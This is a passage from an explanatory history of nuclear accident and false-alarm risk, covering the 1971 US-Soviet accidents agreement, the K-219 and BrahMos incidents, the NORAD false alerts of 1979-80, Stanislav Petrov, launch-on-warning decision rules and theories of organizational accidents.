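Article 3 requires each country to tell the other if its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with those systems or their communications. The duty again applies only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. Here the country that fears an attack has to speak first, which gives the suspected attacker a chance to explain or to reply that it has fired nothing. Interference is included because an attacker might well begin by blinding the other side's radar.

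Article 4 requires each side to give advance notice of planned missile launches, but only those that will go beyond its own territory in the direction of the other party. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, Article 5 requires each side to act in a way that makes misinterpretation less likely, and allows it to offer or request information. Article 6 makes the hotline the main channel for urgent messages, while less urgent ones can go through embassies. The remaining articles provide for consultations when both sides agree to hold them, and bring the agreement into force on signature for an unlimited duration, with no withdrawal clause.

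The agreement has no inspectors to check the safeguards in Article 1. It also has no procedure for assigning fault, no compensation for damage, and no penalty for having an accident or failing to report one. The State Department's account does not explain these omissions, but they suit the agreement's purpose. Inspections would have shown a rival where the safeguards were weak, and a government that expected a penalty for admitting an accident would have had a reason to delay.

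The threat of retaliation still gave governments a strong incentive to notify. A government whose missile is flying toward a rival can expect retaliation if the rival takes it for an attack. That threat may not deter the crew that fires the missile, but leaders who learn of the launch can still choose to warn the rival in time to affect what happens to them.

### A missile fired without authority

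If a sailor on an American missile submarine had gotten around the launch controls in 1972 and sent one missile toward the Soviet Union, the warhead might have landed about fifteen minutes later. Reviewers had found that getting around the controls was possible with the Polaris A-3.

Article 1 required the United States to guard against accidental or unauthorized use, though only to the standard it chose for itself. Article 2 now requires Washington to notify Moscow immediately, but Washington may not yet know what has happened. The submarine's captain must first discover it, break radio silence and convince his headquarters, which uses up part of the fifteen minutes.

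If Soviet radar detects the missile, Article 3 requires Moscow to report an unidentified object, and Washington could first learn of the launch from that report. American officers can then check with the fleet. Because Washington has given no notice of a test under Article 4, Moscow can also rule out a planned test as a harmless explanation.

Article 2 also obliges the United States to try to destroy the missile, but the missiles on American submarines had no self-destruct device like the one Sandia's engineers had proposed. Washington can send the launch point, the likely target and the number of warheads over the hotline, so that people can take shelter and Soviet commanders know to expect only one missile. The United States would also be wise to keep its bombers on the ground, because a general alert would make the message much harder to believe, even though Article 5's rule on avoiding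 misinterpretation formally covers only "other" incidents.

After the warhead lands, Moscow could demand an explanation, money or the sailor's trial, or it could retaliate. No article of the agreement would forbid or support any of these responses, though the agreement gives Soviet leaders better information for choosing among them.

### K-219

Documented cases of a notice under Article 2 are hard to find, and the State Department's history of the agreement mentions none. The closest well-documented case is the accident aboard K-219, a Soviet submarine carrying 16 ballistic missiles and about 30 nuclear warheads. On 3 October 1986, north of Bermuda, leaking missile fuel caused an explosion in one of its launch tubes. Three men died in the blast and fire, and a fourth, Sergey Preminin, died shutting down the reactors. The submarine sank three days later, after a towline broke.

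Moscow informed the United States on the day of the explosion, according to the National Security Archive (2016), which published the transcript of the Politburo's discussion. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* reported at the time that Mikhail Gorbachev's message reached President Reagan two hours before the Soviet news agency TASS announced the fire. In it, Gorbachev assured Reagan there was no danger of a nuclear explosion or accidental launch. The newspaper dated the fire to Saturday, 4 October, a day later than the Archive does, so the exact delay in notification is uncertain.

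This is the kind of message Article 2 calls for, but neither account ties it to the 1971 agreement. The article may not strictly have applied, since Soviet naval experts had ruled out a nuclear detonation. The Archive gives two other reasons for Gorbachev's openness. Secrecy about the Chernobyl reactor disaster that April had badly damaged the Soviet Union's image, and he was due to meet Reagan in Iceland the following week. The Soviet Union had never before publicly reported an accident of this type right after it happened, though it had signed the agreement fifteen years earlier. The agreement gave Moscow a procedure, but politics probably made Gorbachev want to use something like it.

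The message seems to have worked well. Reagan thanked the Soviet side for its speed and openness, and Gorbachev told the Politburo that they should do the same in future. But some of his colleagues feared that the Americans would raise the wreck to study its design, and an article in the National Security Archive's collection describes a worry about sabotage. A country that suffers an accident can also misread it, and Article 2 does little about that because it makes the weapon's owner responsible for explaining what happened.

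### Regular notice of launches

The agreements of the late 1980s mostly covered routine messages. In 1985 Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to study a proposal for centers to reduce nuclear risk, which had grown out of consultations with Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner. An agreement signed on 15 September 1987 created two Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the State Department in Washington and the other now in the Russian Defense Ministry in Moscow. They opened in April 1988 with a fax link over two satellite circuits.

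The centers carry scheduled notices, beginning with the launch notices under Article 4 of the 1971 agreement, and either side can send extra messages as a gesture of good will. Operators who handle routine messages every week are less likely to mishandle an urgent one. The centers' staff also meet at least once a year. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* makes clear that the centers do not manage crises, for which heads of government keep the hotline.

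Article 4 left large gaps in what the two sides had to announce. The Soviet Union did not have to give notice of a test missile flying from Kazakhstan to Kamchatka, because it stayed over Soviet territory. A 1972 agreement on incidents at sea required the two sides to warn ships and aircraft about dangerous areas, but they did not have to disclose that the danger was a missile. The SALT II treaty would have required notice of some additional launches from land, but it never entered into force.

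The launch notification agreement of 31 May 1988, reproduced in Russian Life's *ICBM Launch Agreement* (2009), closed these gaps for long-range missiles. Each side must give the other the planned date, launch area and impact area at least 24 hours before launching any intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice stays valid for four days, so a short weather delay doesn't require a new one. For a launch at sea, the notice need only name the body of water or the quarter of an ocean, which warns the other side without revealing where the submarine is.

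These notices also help with unauthorized launches, which nobody can announce in advance. When both countries report every test, an unreported missile stands out, and the duty officer can ask about it at once. A false notice would be poor cover for an attack because it gives an impact area, and a missile heading for Washington would not match it.

### India's stray missile

India and Pakistan signed a similar accidents agreement in New Delhi on 21 February 2007. The *Agreement on Reducing the Risk from Accidents Relating to Nuclear Weapons*, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, closely follows the 1971 model, including the phrase about safeguards each side "deems necessary". Each country must immediately report a nuclear-weapon accident that could spread fallout across the border or create a risk of nuclear war, and must act quickly to limit the radiation. The agreement names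 two hotlines, one between the foreign secretaries and one between the directors general of military operations.

The India-Pakistan agreement is narrower than the American-Soviet one in other ways. It covers accidents but does not mention unauthorized use, and it has no equivalent of the duty to report unidentified objects on radar. It also lasts only five years at a time. *India responds positively to Pakistan's proposal for extension in the bilateral Agreement* (Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2017) records renewals in 2012 and 2017, the second running to 2022.

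On 9 March 2022, days after that term was due to end, the Indian Air Force accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. Pakistani air defense detected a fast object over India at 6:43 p.m., according to a military briefing reprinted in Indian Defence Industries' *Accidental Firing of BrahMos* (2022). The missile crossed the border and came down near the city of Mian Channu. It damaged some houses but killed nobody.

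India did not use the military hotline. Bloomberg News' *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Indian officers were busy shutting down the other missiles to prevent further launches. After hearing nothing for a day, Pakistan made the incident public on 10 March. India's defense ministry acknowledged the firing on 11 March, blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance and called the incident "deeply regrettable", according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022).

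Bloomberg's unnamed sources also said that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because its first assessment suggested something was amiss. If they were right, Pakistan's own judgment prevented a strike, and India's explanation came too late to help. Pakistan's military spokesman said publicly that the missile was certainly unarmed and that he would leave it to India to explain the intention behind it. Conditions were also favorable. The Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement* (2024) points out that a ceasefire in Kashmir, which both countries claim, had held for a year and that each army was preoccupied with a different border.

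India may not have broken the 2007 agreement, even if it was still in force. The missile carried no nuclear warhead and could not have spread fallout, although it arguably created a risk of nuclear war. A separate 2005 agreement requires at least 72 hours' notice of ballistic missile tests (Kimball 2022, *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*), but it does not cover cruise missiles, and nobody could have given advance notice of an accidental launch. Rules like those of 1971 might have required Pakistan to report the object on its radar, but with only minutes or seconds of flight, Pakistan would have been unlikely to get an answer before the missile landed.

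India's air force dismissed three officers in August, saying they had departed from standard procedures, Janes (2022) reported. When one of them challenged his dismissal in court, a government lawyer argued that the missile launch "could have led to a situation of war", according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*. Pakistan protested and complained to the United Nations but did not retaliate with force.

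The two countries did not extend the rules to cruise missiles afterward, in part because calm had kept the accident from escalating. The Stimson Center argues that the accident never became frightening enough to force a change, and that India would have seen a new agreement as conceding Pakistan's criticism. India also presents its cruise missiles as non-nuclear and did not want an agreement that put them in the same category as its nuclear ballistic missiles.

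### Messages that come late, or that nobody believes

The serious objection to all of these agreements is that a message may arrive after the recipient has decided how to respond, or that the recipient may not believe it. India's message about the BrahMos missile took two days, and some Pakistani commentators did not accept it. The Pakistani research institute CISS suggested that India might have wanted to test Pakistan's response and its own new air defenses, and The Express Tribune's *BrahMos misadventure* (2022), an opinion article, speculated about preparations for a first strike. India's account changed from a technical malfunction in March to human error in August, which is consistent with an honest investigation, but a suspicious reader could take it as evidence of a lie.

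How much a message should change a government's mind depends on how likely an attacker would be to send the same one. In terms of odds,

odds of attack after the message = odds before × P(message if attack) / P(message if accident).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government detects a missile and thinks there is a 20% chance that it is a deliberate attack. It expects its rival to report a real accident 90% of the time and to send the same report falsely in half of its attacks. If a report arrives, the odds of an attack fall from 1/4 to 1/4 × 0.5/0.9, which is a probability of about 12%. If attackers always sent the false report, it would give no reassurance.

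Silence is informative too. With the same numbers, if no message comes, the odds of an attack become 1/4 × 0.5/0.1, a probability of about 56%. A duty to notify therefore has an awkward effect. The more reliably governments report their accidents, the more alarming silence becomes, even if a government is silent only because its officers are confused or busy with the other launchers. The agreement therefore depends on practiced operators and on people with authority to send a first message before they know the cause.

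A false notification is easier to detect when the recipient can compare it with other evidence. No one will believe a government that says it launched one missile by mistake if radar shows two hundred. A notification is also more credible if it gives the target and time of impact, because an attacker who gave these truthfully would be helping the defense. Notification is less useful against a small, deliberate probe of the kind CISS described, since one missile fired on purpose looks the same as one fired by mistake. Even then, a false message mainly delays the response, which matters less to a country whose forces can survive a first strike and retaliate later.

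Late notification is harder to fix. Better equipment speeds up transmission, but someone still has to discover the accident and decide to admit it, and a missile fired between neighboring countries may land before that happens. The message is then useful mainly for decisions after impact, including whether to retaliate and whether to expect a second missile.

### What still operates in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, 2026). The launch notices have continued. On 5 March the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that the agreement on notifying missile launches was working (RIA Novosti, *Соглашение с США об уведомлениях о пусках ракет работает, заявил Рябков*, 2026). In August the Russian foreign ministry said again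 that Russia gives the United States such notices on a reciprocal basis (RT, *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет*, 2026). Both outlets belong to the Russian state, but Russia would have little to gain by falsely claiming to send notices, since the United States could say it had not received them. The notices go through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, so that link is presumably working as well.

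The evidence that the hotline and the 1971 agreement are still in force is older. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* lists both as in force in January 2020, and the 1971 agreement has no end date. The agreement may have become more useful since New START lapsed. Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* warns that if someone now blinds or interferes with a warning satellite, analysts could suspect that an attack has begun. Article 3 of the agreement still requires the two countries to notify each other of signs of interference, though it does not forbid interference. The two governments agreed in February to resume talks between their militaries, according to Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026).

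China has no comparable arrangement with the United States. In July 2026 it tested a submarine-launched missile over the Pacific after giving several countries only a few hours' notice. The next month the United States and forty other countries called for at least 24 hours' notice of such launches, the same period as in the 1988 agreement, but China rejected the statement (Gokce 2026, *41 nations urge 24-hour advance notice for ballistic missile, space launches*). It is unclear whether India and Pakistan renewed their accidents agreement after the term that ended in 2022.

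## False alarms and the decision to wait

In Schelling's 1960 article, an accident becomes a war through a leader's decision. When a warning system reports an attack, leaders may have only minutes to make that decision. Pakistan had to interpret only one missile in 2022, and it had already landed. An American or Soviet leader warned of hundreds of incoming missiles would have had to choose between firing before they landed and waiting to find out whether the warning was false.

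### From the sensors to the president

Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) described the American warning system in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine shortly after launch. Radars then tracked the missile, within minutes if it came from a submarine and several minutes later if it came from a silo in the Soviet Union. Heat detectors and radars respond to different physical effects, so something that causes a false alarm in one should not cause one in the other.

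Four command posts received the results: the headquarters of NORAD (the joint American and Canadian air defense command) inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, SAC headquarters in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and a backup for it in Maryland. The satellites and the Pave Paws radar, which watched for submarine-launched missiles, sent their data directly to all four. Other sensors reported only to NORAD, which analyzed their data and sent its conclusions to the other three. An officer at SAC could therefore compare NORAD's report of a submarine attack with the data that came directly from the sensors.

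If the data looked threatening or ambiguous, the posts conferred. The duty officers held a missile display conference, which ended when NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat. If he thought there might be one, more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, joined a threat assessment conference, and steps to protect the forces began. A missile attack conference would have included the president, but none had taken place.

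The duty officers had plenty of practice assessing warnings. The satellites had to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, so they also picked up natural sources of heat. In 1979 there were 1,544 routine display conferences and another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980 there were 2,159 and 69, respectively. Only four events in the two years led to a threat assessment conference.

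A Soviet land-based missile needed about 30 minutes to reach the United States. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes of warning, while the older northern radars gave about 15 and an early system for detecting submarine missiles gave three to seven. A 1975 RAND report, published by the National Security Archive (2019), estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president decided to launch. With 15 minutes of warning, that left about eight minutes to check the data, find the president and let him think, and with seven minutes or less it left no time for any of these steps.

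In 1961 Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, assured a senator that 15 minutes was enough to assess a warning, hold an emergency conference and launch the bombers on alert and many of the missiles. A critique from the Carter administration conceded that a president could decide in a few minutes but objected that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so."

### What an alarm is worth

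Take some invented figures. On an ordinary night the chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000. The sensors catch 99% of attacks and raise a false alarm on 1 night in 1,000. When the alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is under way is

(0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 1%.

Ten million such nights would bring 100 attacks, of which the sensors would catch 99. They would also bring about 10,000 false alarms, so an alarm would be about a hundred times more likely to be false than real.

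Now suppose that during a crisis, the chance of an attack on a given night is 1 in 100. Ten million such nights would bring 99,000 correct alarms and 9,900 false ones, so an alarm would mean an attack about 91% of the time. The sensors are the same as before, and only the estimated chance of an attack before the alarm has changed.

That starting figure is also the hardest to get right, because nobody can look up how often nuclear attacks happen. A leader who has spent weeks reading about enemy preparations might put the chance of an attack at 1 in 100 when it is really 1 in 10,000. After the alarm, he would then think an attack was 91% likely when the right figure was about 9%.

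The real American system may have produced false alarms more often than the invented one. It led to four threat assessment conferences in less than two years, or roughly one every 150 nights. If each counts as a false alarm and the other figures stay the same, an alarm during the crisis would correspond to a real attack only about 60% of the time.

A second sensor helps a great deal. Suppose a radar also catches 99% of attacks and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting an attack when the satellites raise a false alarm. If the satellites raise an alarm in the crisis but the radar shows nothing when missiles should be visible, the chance of an attack falls from 91% to about 9%. If both report an attack on an ordinary night, the chance rises from 1% with the satellites alone to about 91%. As with the two safety devices in a warhead, this works only if the sensors' errors are unrelated.

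### The rule for launching

Let P be the chance of an attack after weighing all the evidence. Let W be the extra loss from waiting if the attack is real, and M the loss from a mistaken launch if it is not. Launching makes sense only if

P × W > (1 − P) × M,

which is the same as requiring P to be greater than M / (M + W).

W, the added harm from waiting when an attack is real, is much smaller than the total damage from the attack. Launching at once does not stop warheads already on their way, so the cities they are aimed at are hit either way. A prompt launch can mainly save the country's own missiles, which might otherwise be destroyed in their silos, and its ability to order retaliation. M, the harm from a mistaken launch, includes the deaths from both the launch and the other side's retaliation.

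Suppose M is 100, in arbitrary units. A country with most of its weapons on hidden submarines loses little by waiting, so let W be 1. Its leader should launch only if he is more than 99% sure the attack is real. If most of a country's weapons are in vulnerable silos and W is 50, the threshold drops to about 67%. After an alarm in the crisis, when the chance of a real attack is 91%, the first leader would wait and the second would launch on the same evidence. On the ordinary night, when the chance is 1%, both would wait.

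Deterrence affects this rule by raising M, because a rival's threat to retaliate makes a mistaken launch worse. But the leader multiplies M by the chance that the alarm is false. If he is 91% sure the alarm is real, he gives the rival's threat only 9% of its full weight.

The same rule covers smaller steps. Starting a bomber's engines does almost no harm if the alarm is false, so it makes sense even when the chance of an attack is very low. Bombers can also turn back, while missiles cannot. For this reason, a planning board of the National Security Council called it "essential" around 1960 not to launch missiles on a false warning. Precautions still carry some risk, because the other side may notice them. When reporters asked after the alarms of 1979 and 1980 whether an American alert could trigger a Soviet one and start a chain reaction, a defense official said he hoped the Soviet Union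 had the same safeguards.

A leader can also wait for radar data before deciding whether to launch. Waiting does little harm as long as the missiles can still be launched before they are hit.

### Forces that can wait

Survivable forces, which can still retaliate after absorbing a first strike, reduce W directly. In 1962 McNamara refused to deploy an early infrared warning satellite, partly because hardened silos made early warning less important. A witness recalled that an Air Force general defended the satellite as a way to launch on warning. McNamara replied furiously that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if it had to build 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure that enough survived.

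The idea of launch on warning returned in the early 1970s, when a new generation of infrared satellites entered service. Blair, the former Minuteman officer, remembered practicing it a hundred times between 1972 and 1974. By the end of the decade the Carter administration had added "launch under attack" to the war plan. The Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the two terms identically, though Blair thought SAC used "launch under attack" for a launch that waited for some confirmation. Officials first envisioned a strike by land-based missiles alone, but SAC persuaded Defense Secretary Harold Brown that it had to include bombers and submarines.

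Relying on launch on warning increases W. If planners count on launching the missiles before they are hit, they have less reason to pay for stronger silos or more submarines. A leader who then decides to wait may lose weapons that the war plan assumed would already be in the air. The plan also gives him less time to find out whether the warning is true.

Brown had argued in 1970 that launch on warning could make a Soviet attack on the Minuteman fields "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition. An attacker who expects to hit empty silos has less reason to attack, so the policy might lower the chance of an attack every night, but it adds danger on the few nights when there is a false alarm. Paul Nitze, who had worked on nuclear policy under several presidents, thought launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis, which is also when an alarm is most convincing.

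William Odom, an Army officer on Carter's White House staff, made a more practical case against prompt launch in the autumn of 1979. He thought the warning systems could not reliably show that the missiles were under attack. He also argued that the American missiles would arrive at "empty Soviet silos", and that explosions from the first American strike might destroy American missiles sent later. If he was right, a prompt launch would save less than its supporters believed, and W was smaller too.

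President Reagan tried to keep the deterrent effect of launch on warning without committing to it. His directive on nuclear war planning stated that the United States would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner" but would leave Soviet planners very uncertain about what it would do. But the uncertainty was believable only if crews practiced launching on warning. Blair argued that once the option was in the war plan, it weakened older safeguards, such as waiting for confirmation that an attack was in progress. George W. Bush criticized the posture as a candidate and Barack Obama criticized it as president, but neither ended it.

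### Test data on live screens

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon called Odom to say that a radar on the West Coast had detected a submarine-launched missile. He wrote in a memo that day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom 1979), that the radar had reported the detection with high confidence and predicted impact 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The duty officer considered making a more urgent call that would have brought in the defense secretary, but decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

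The radar, at Mount Hebo in Oregon, had actually picked up a rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom told his superior, Zbigniew Brzezinski, that the call had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes" (quoted in the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, 2022).

The alarm of 9 November was much larger. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data somehow reached the live warning displays. Press reports blamed a technician who had loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive calls this a distortion, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced. According to a memorandum for President Carter, also published by the Archive, the system automatically sent the warning to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain.

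The display was convincing because the software was meant to imitate a real war. Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the display showed an all-out strike on command centers, bombers and land-based missiles, and that it appeared in several places at once, which made a local fault seem unlikely. But all the screens were repeating the same mistake in NORAD's computers, so their agreement was not evidence of an attack. The sensors, which provided independent evidence, had detected nothing.

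Ten fighters and the president's emergency airborne command post took off before the alarm ended, but the president was not aboard. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to telephone Carter, Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski, and its connection to the November alarm is doubtful. Officials told the New York Times at the time that the warning had not been urgent enough to notify top leaders.

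The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried about reports that American leaders had not known about it. The reply, based on a Pentagon draft, called Moscow's complaint "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, found the reply gratuitously insulting. He also wrote that such alarms were not rare and that he was disturbed by the complacency about them.

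NORAD had been testing software on the same computers it used to watch for missiles. It built a separate test center in Colorado Springs at a cost of $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. The new center removed the cause of the November alarm, but it could not have prevented the next one, which began in the equipment that sent messages out.

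### A forty-six-cent chip

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the display at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose officers had no sign of any launch. SAC's duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft anyway and had them start the engines.

The display then cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed aboard. The display soon showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's screens showed submarine missiles. Hart and Goldwater found that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed nothing, the displayed attack followed no sensible pattern, and the attack looked different at different command posts.

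Ending the alert was less orderly. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference mainly to make sure everyone understood that there was no threat. But the procedure for that conference also required the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for takeoff, and the plane took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was happening.

NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and on the afternoon of 6 June the false attack appeared again. Bomber crews returned to their aircraft and started their engines. Investigators traced the problem to a 46-cent integrated circuit in a device that formatted NORAD's messages for transmission. NORAD continually sent test messages to check that its lines were open. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the faulty chip had been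 randomly replacing zeros with twos. Brown told Carter on 7 June that NORAD had not reproduced the suspected circuit's failure in tests, though a later engineering analysis still attributed the fault to it.

NORAD made several changes:

- New software checked that an outgoing message matched the data that had gone into it.
- A new display let NORAD's officers see what they were sending to the other command posts, which they had previously had no way of knowing.
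- Line-check messages no longer looked like attack warnings with the numbers set to zero.
- SAC's duty officer, who had been under orders to alert the bombers at any sign of attack, now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first under most conditions.

The last change used the comparison that had exposed the mistake in June. It slightly delayed the bombers' response but reduced false starts.

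Hart and Goldwater insisted that the United States had not been close to launching a nuclear war, but the GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators are probably right that missiles were not close to being launched, since no one convened the conference that would have included the president. But the June data were recognizably false because they made no sense, and the next fault might produce plausible data. The senators' own worry was that officers busy tracking down a stray signal might not have recognized a real attack that followed it.

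Brown warned Carter that another malfunction might cause another false alert, but he was confident that the people reading the data would prevent anything irreversible. The fixes had addressed the known faults, but GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of the 1985 testimony, notes that false events continued. Sagan traces such failures to how the organizations and their systems were built.

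### Stanislav Petrov

The Soviet Union put its own early-warning satellites, Oko ("eye"), into service in late 1982, before they were fully ready. In September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, the secret center near Moscow that received their data. He was an engineer who normally worked on the system's software and took regular shifts there to keep up with it. Relations with Washington were very bad. Three weeks earlier, Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard.

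Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded and a panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH". A satellite had reported a missile from Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable, according to *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025), which retells the story from the journalist David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*. Four more reports followed, and the panel changed to "MISSILE ATTACK". The system automatically passed the alerts up the chain of command. Petrov called his superiors and told them the alarm was false.

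He later gave several reasons. He had learned in training that an American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, but he was seeing five. He also distrusted the new satellites, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016). Neither the ground radars nor the optical observations at the center confirmed a launch.

The small number of missiles was good evidence of a false alarm. Suppose, again with invented figures, that only one real attack in a hundred would begin with five missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few. If Petrov had first put the chance of an attack at 91%, the number of missiles alone would have lowered it to about 17%. The same reasoning would have misled him at NORAD in November 1979, when the simulated attack was as large as a real one.

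The importance of the blank radars is harder to judge because his accounts of the timing differ. In the usual version he had about ten minutes to decide, but he told the Russian news agency TASS that he had called his superiors after two. Ground radars detect a land-based missile only some minutes after launch, when it has risen above their horizon. If he called after two minutes, he could have learned very little from the blank radars by then, and they would only have confirmed his judgment later.

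Investigators eventually traced the alarm to the satellite Cosmos 1382, which had registered sunlight reflected from cloud tops as missile launches. Engineers rewrote the software to filter out such reflections, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). By Petrov's account, his commander, Yuri Votintsev, praised him at first, but investigators then reprimanded him for failing to record events in the duty log. He believed he received no official reward because rewarding him would have meant blaming someone for the faulty system, and its designers were influential.

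Petrov is not the only source for the false alarm. Votintsev, who had commanded the Soviet missile-defense forces, disclosed it in the early 1990s, and Vasily Lata, a retired lieutenant general, has also described it. But accounts of what Petrov thought that night, and how the investigators treated him, come mostly from interviews he gave years later.

PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), an article from a Russian security institute, collects inconsistencies in those interviews. In some, Petrov said he was forbidden to use information from the soldiers watching the monitors, and in others he said the lack of confirmation from them helped him decide. He described a red button at his post that was not connected to anything, but Lata denies there was ever a button. Petrov gave his wife's health, the log and the search for a scapegoat as reasons for leaving the army, but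 the article claims he was discharged for disclosing the incident without permission. This is hard to reconcile with its statement that the incident first became public in a 1993 interview with Votintsev.

The article is openly hostile to Petrov's fame, which it attributes to Western propaganda, and it relies heavily on a letter from Lata. Still, the inconsistencies are a reason to trust the outline of the story more than its details, though not a reason to doubt that Petrov reported the alarm as false.

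### If Petrov had confirmed the attack

Petrov could not launch anything. His job was to report alarms and, according to the PIR Center, did not include analyzing them. The main warning center above him would have compared the satellite data with data from other sensors before informing the leaders who could order retaliation. Lata adds that the satellites were still in trial operation and were not yet part of the system for controlling the missiles.

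Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces whom Korducki interviewed, is confident that "nobody would've launched anything based on that information." The alert would have passed through several higher command centers, any of which could have recognized the mistake. If none had, Soviet leaders would first have issued a preliminary command, which only made it possible to transmit a launch order. They would have given the order itself after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. In terms of the launch rule, the Soviet Union had planned for a small W, so it could wait.

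Blair took the opposite view. He thought Soviet leaders would have chosen to retaliate if they heard that an attack was under way and had only a couple of minutes to decide. According to the National Security Archive, he also argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet strategy as the warning systems improved. The little documentary evidence about Soviet strategy that is public suggests that planners at first thought their warning systems too poor for a quick launch. It also suggests that launching under attack became more realistic by the early 1980s, mainly because some missiles could withstand nearby explosions.

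Podvig's account fits the situation in September 1983 better. The satellites were new and unreliable, and a general who received Petrov's report could still wait for the radars. A mistaken confirmation would probably have led to a preliminary command at most. That would still have been dangerous during a crisis, particularly if American intelligence had noticed it. The officers above Petrov might also have taken his confirmation as independent evidence of an attack, although he had only the satellite data.

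Podvig doubts that Petrov prevented a war, but still thinks it took courage to contradict a computer system the Soviet military was fiercely proud of. A similar false alarm might matter more today. The National Security Archive takes Vladimir Putin's October 2018 description of Russian policy as a strong sign that Russia now plans to launch on warning.

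## Why organizations limit nuclear safety

The American false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 both grew out of precautions. The first arose from a software test and the second from a routine check of the communication lines. Engineers dealt with both faults, but researchers who study hazardous organizations have disagreed since the 1980s about whether continuing to find and fix such faults can make a disastrous one very unlikely.

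### Two theories of accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow began developing normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. *Normal Accidents*, first published in 1984, argues that a major accident is almost inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, however well people run them (Perrow, 1999).

A system has interactive complexity when its parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned and its operators cannot readily see. Ten parts make 45 pairs that might interact, and a hundred parts make 4,950, so engineers soon have more combinations than they can test. A system is tightly coupled when each step follows the last quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack for anyone to stop and think, as in a nuclear power plant. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because if two departments book the same room, somebody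 can move a class.

Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, not because they are common. He also saw a contradiction in managing such a system. Tight coupling requires crews who follow procedures exactly, while complexity requires people on the spot who can depart from them when something unforeseen happens.

High reliability theorists are more hopeful, and think good design, redundancy, training and culture can make hazardous organizations very safe. The theory came from Todd LaPorte and his colleagues at Berkeley, who studied organizations such as aircraft carriers during normal operations instead of starting from accidents. Bourrier, in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, credits them with reviving this kind of research.

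The philosopher Daniel Little lists the theory's conditions in *High reliability organizations* (2019). The organization needs independent backup channels, a strong safety culture and continuous training. It must learn from accidents and near misses, use simulations to imagine failures that have not happened yet, and give authority to the people closest to a problem. The last condition responds to Perrow's contradiction, since people with the same training can improvise in ways their superiors would approve of.

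The theories lead to different expectations for a nuclear arsenal even if no accidental war occurs. If high reliability theory is right, backups should catch most errors, each near miss should lead to a repair, and the same error should rarely recur. If Perrow is right, new combinations of errors should keep causing near misses, and safety devices should help cause some of them.

John Carroll of MIT and his co-authors think the two camps have talked past each other, partly because neither clearly separated reliability from safety. A part is reliable if it does what its designers specified, but reliable parts can still make a dangerous system. At Goldsboro, the lanyards pulled the safing pins out of the bombs as designed, but they did so as the aircraft broke apart.

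### Sagan's test

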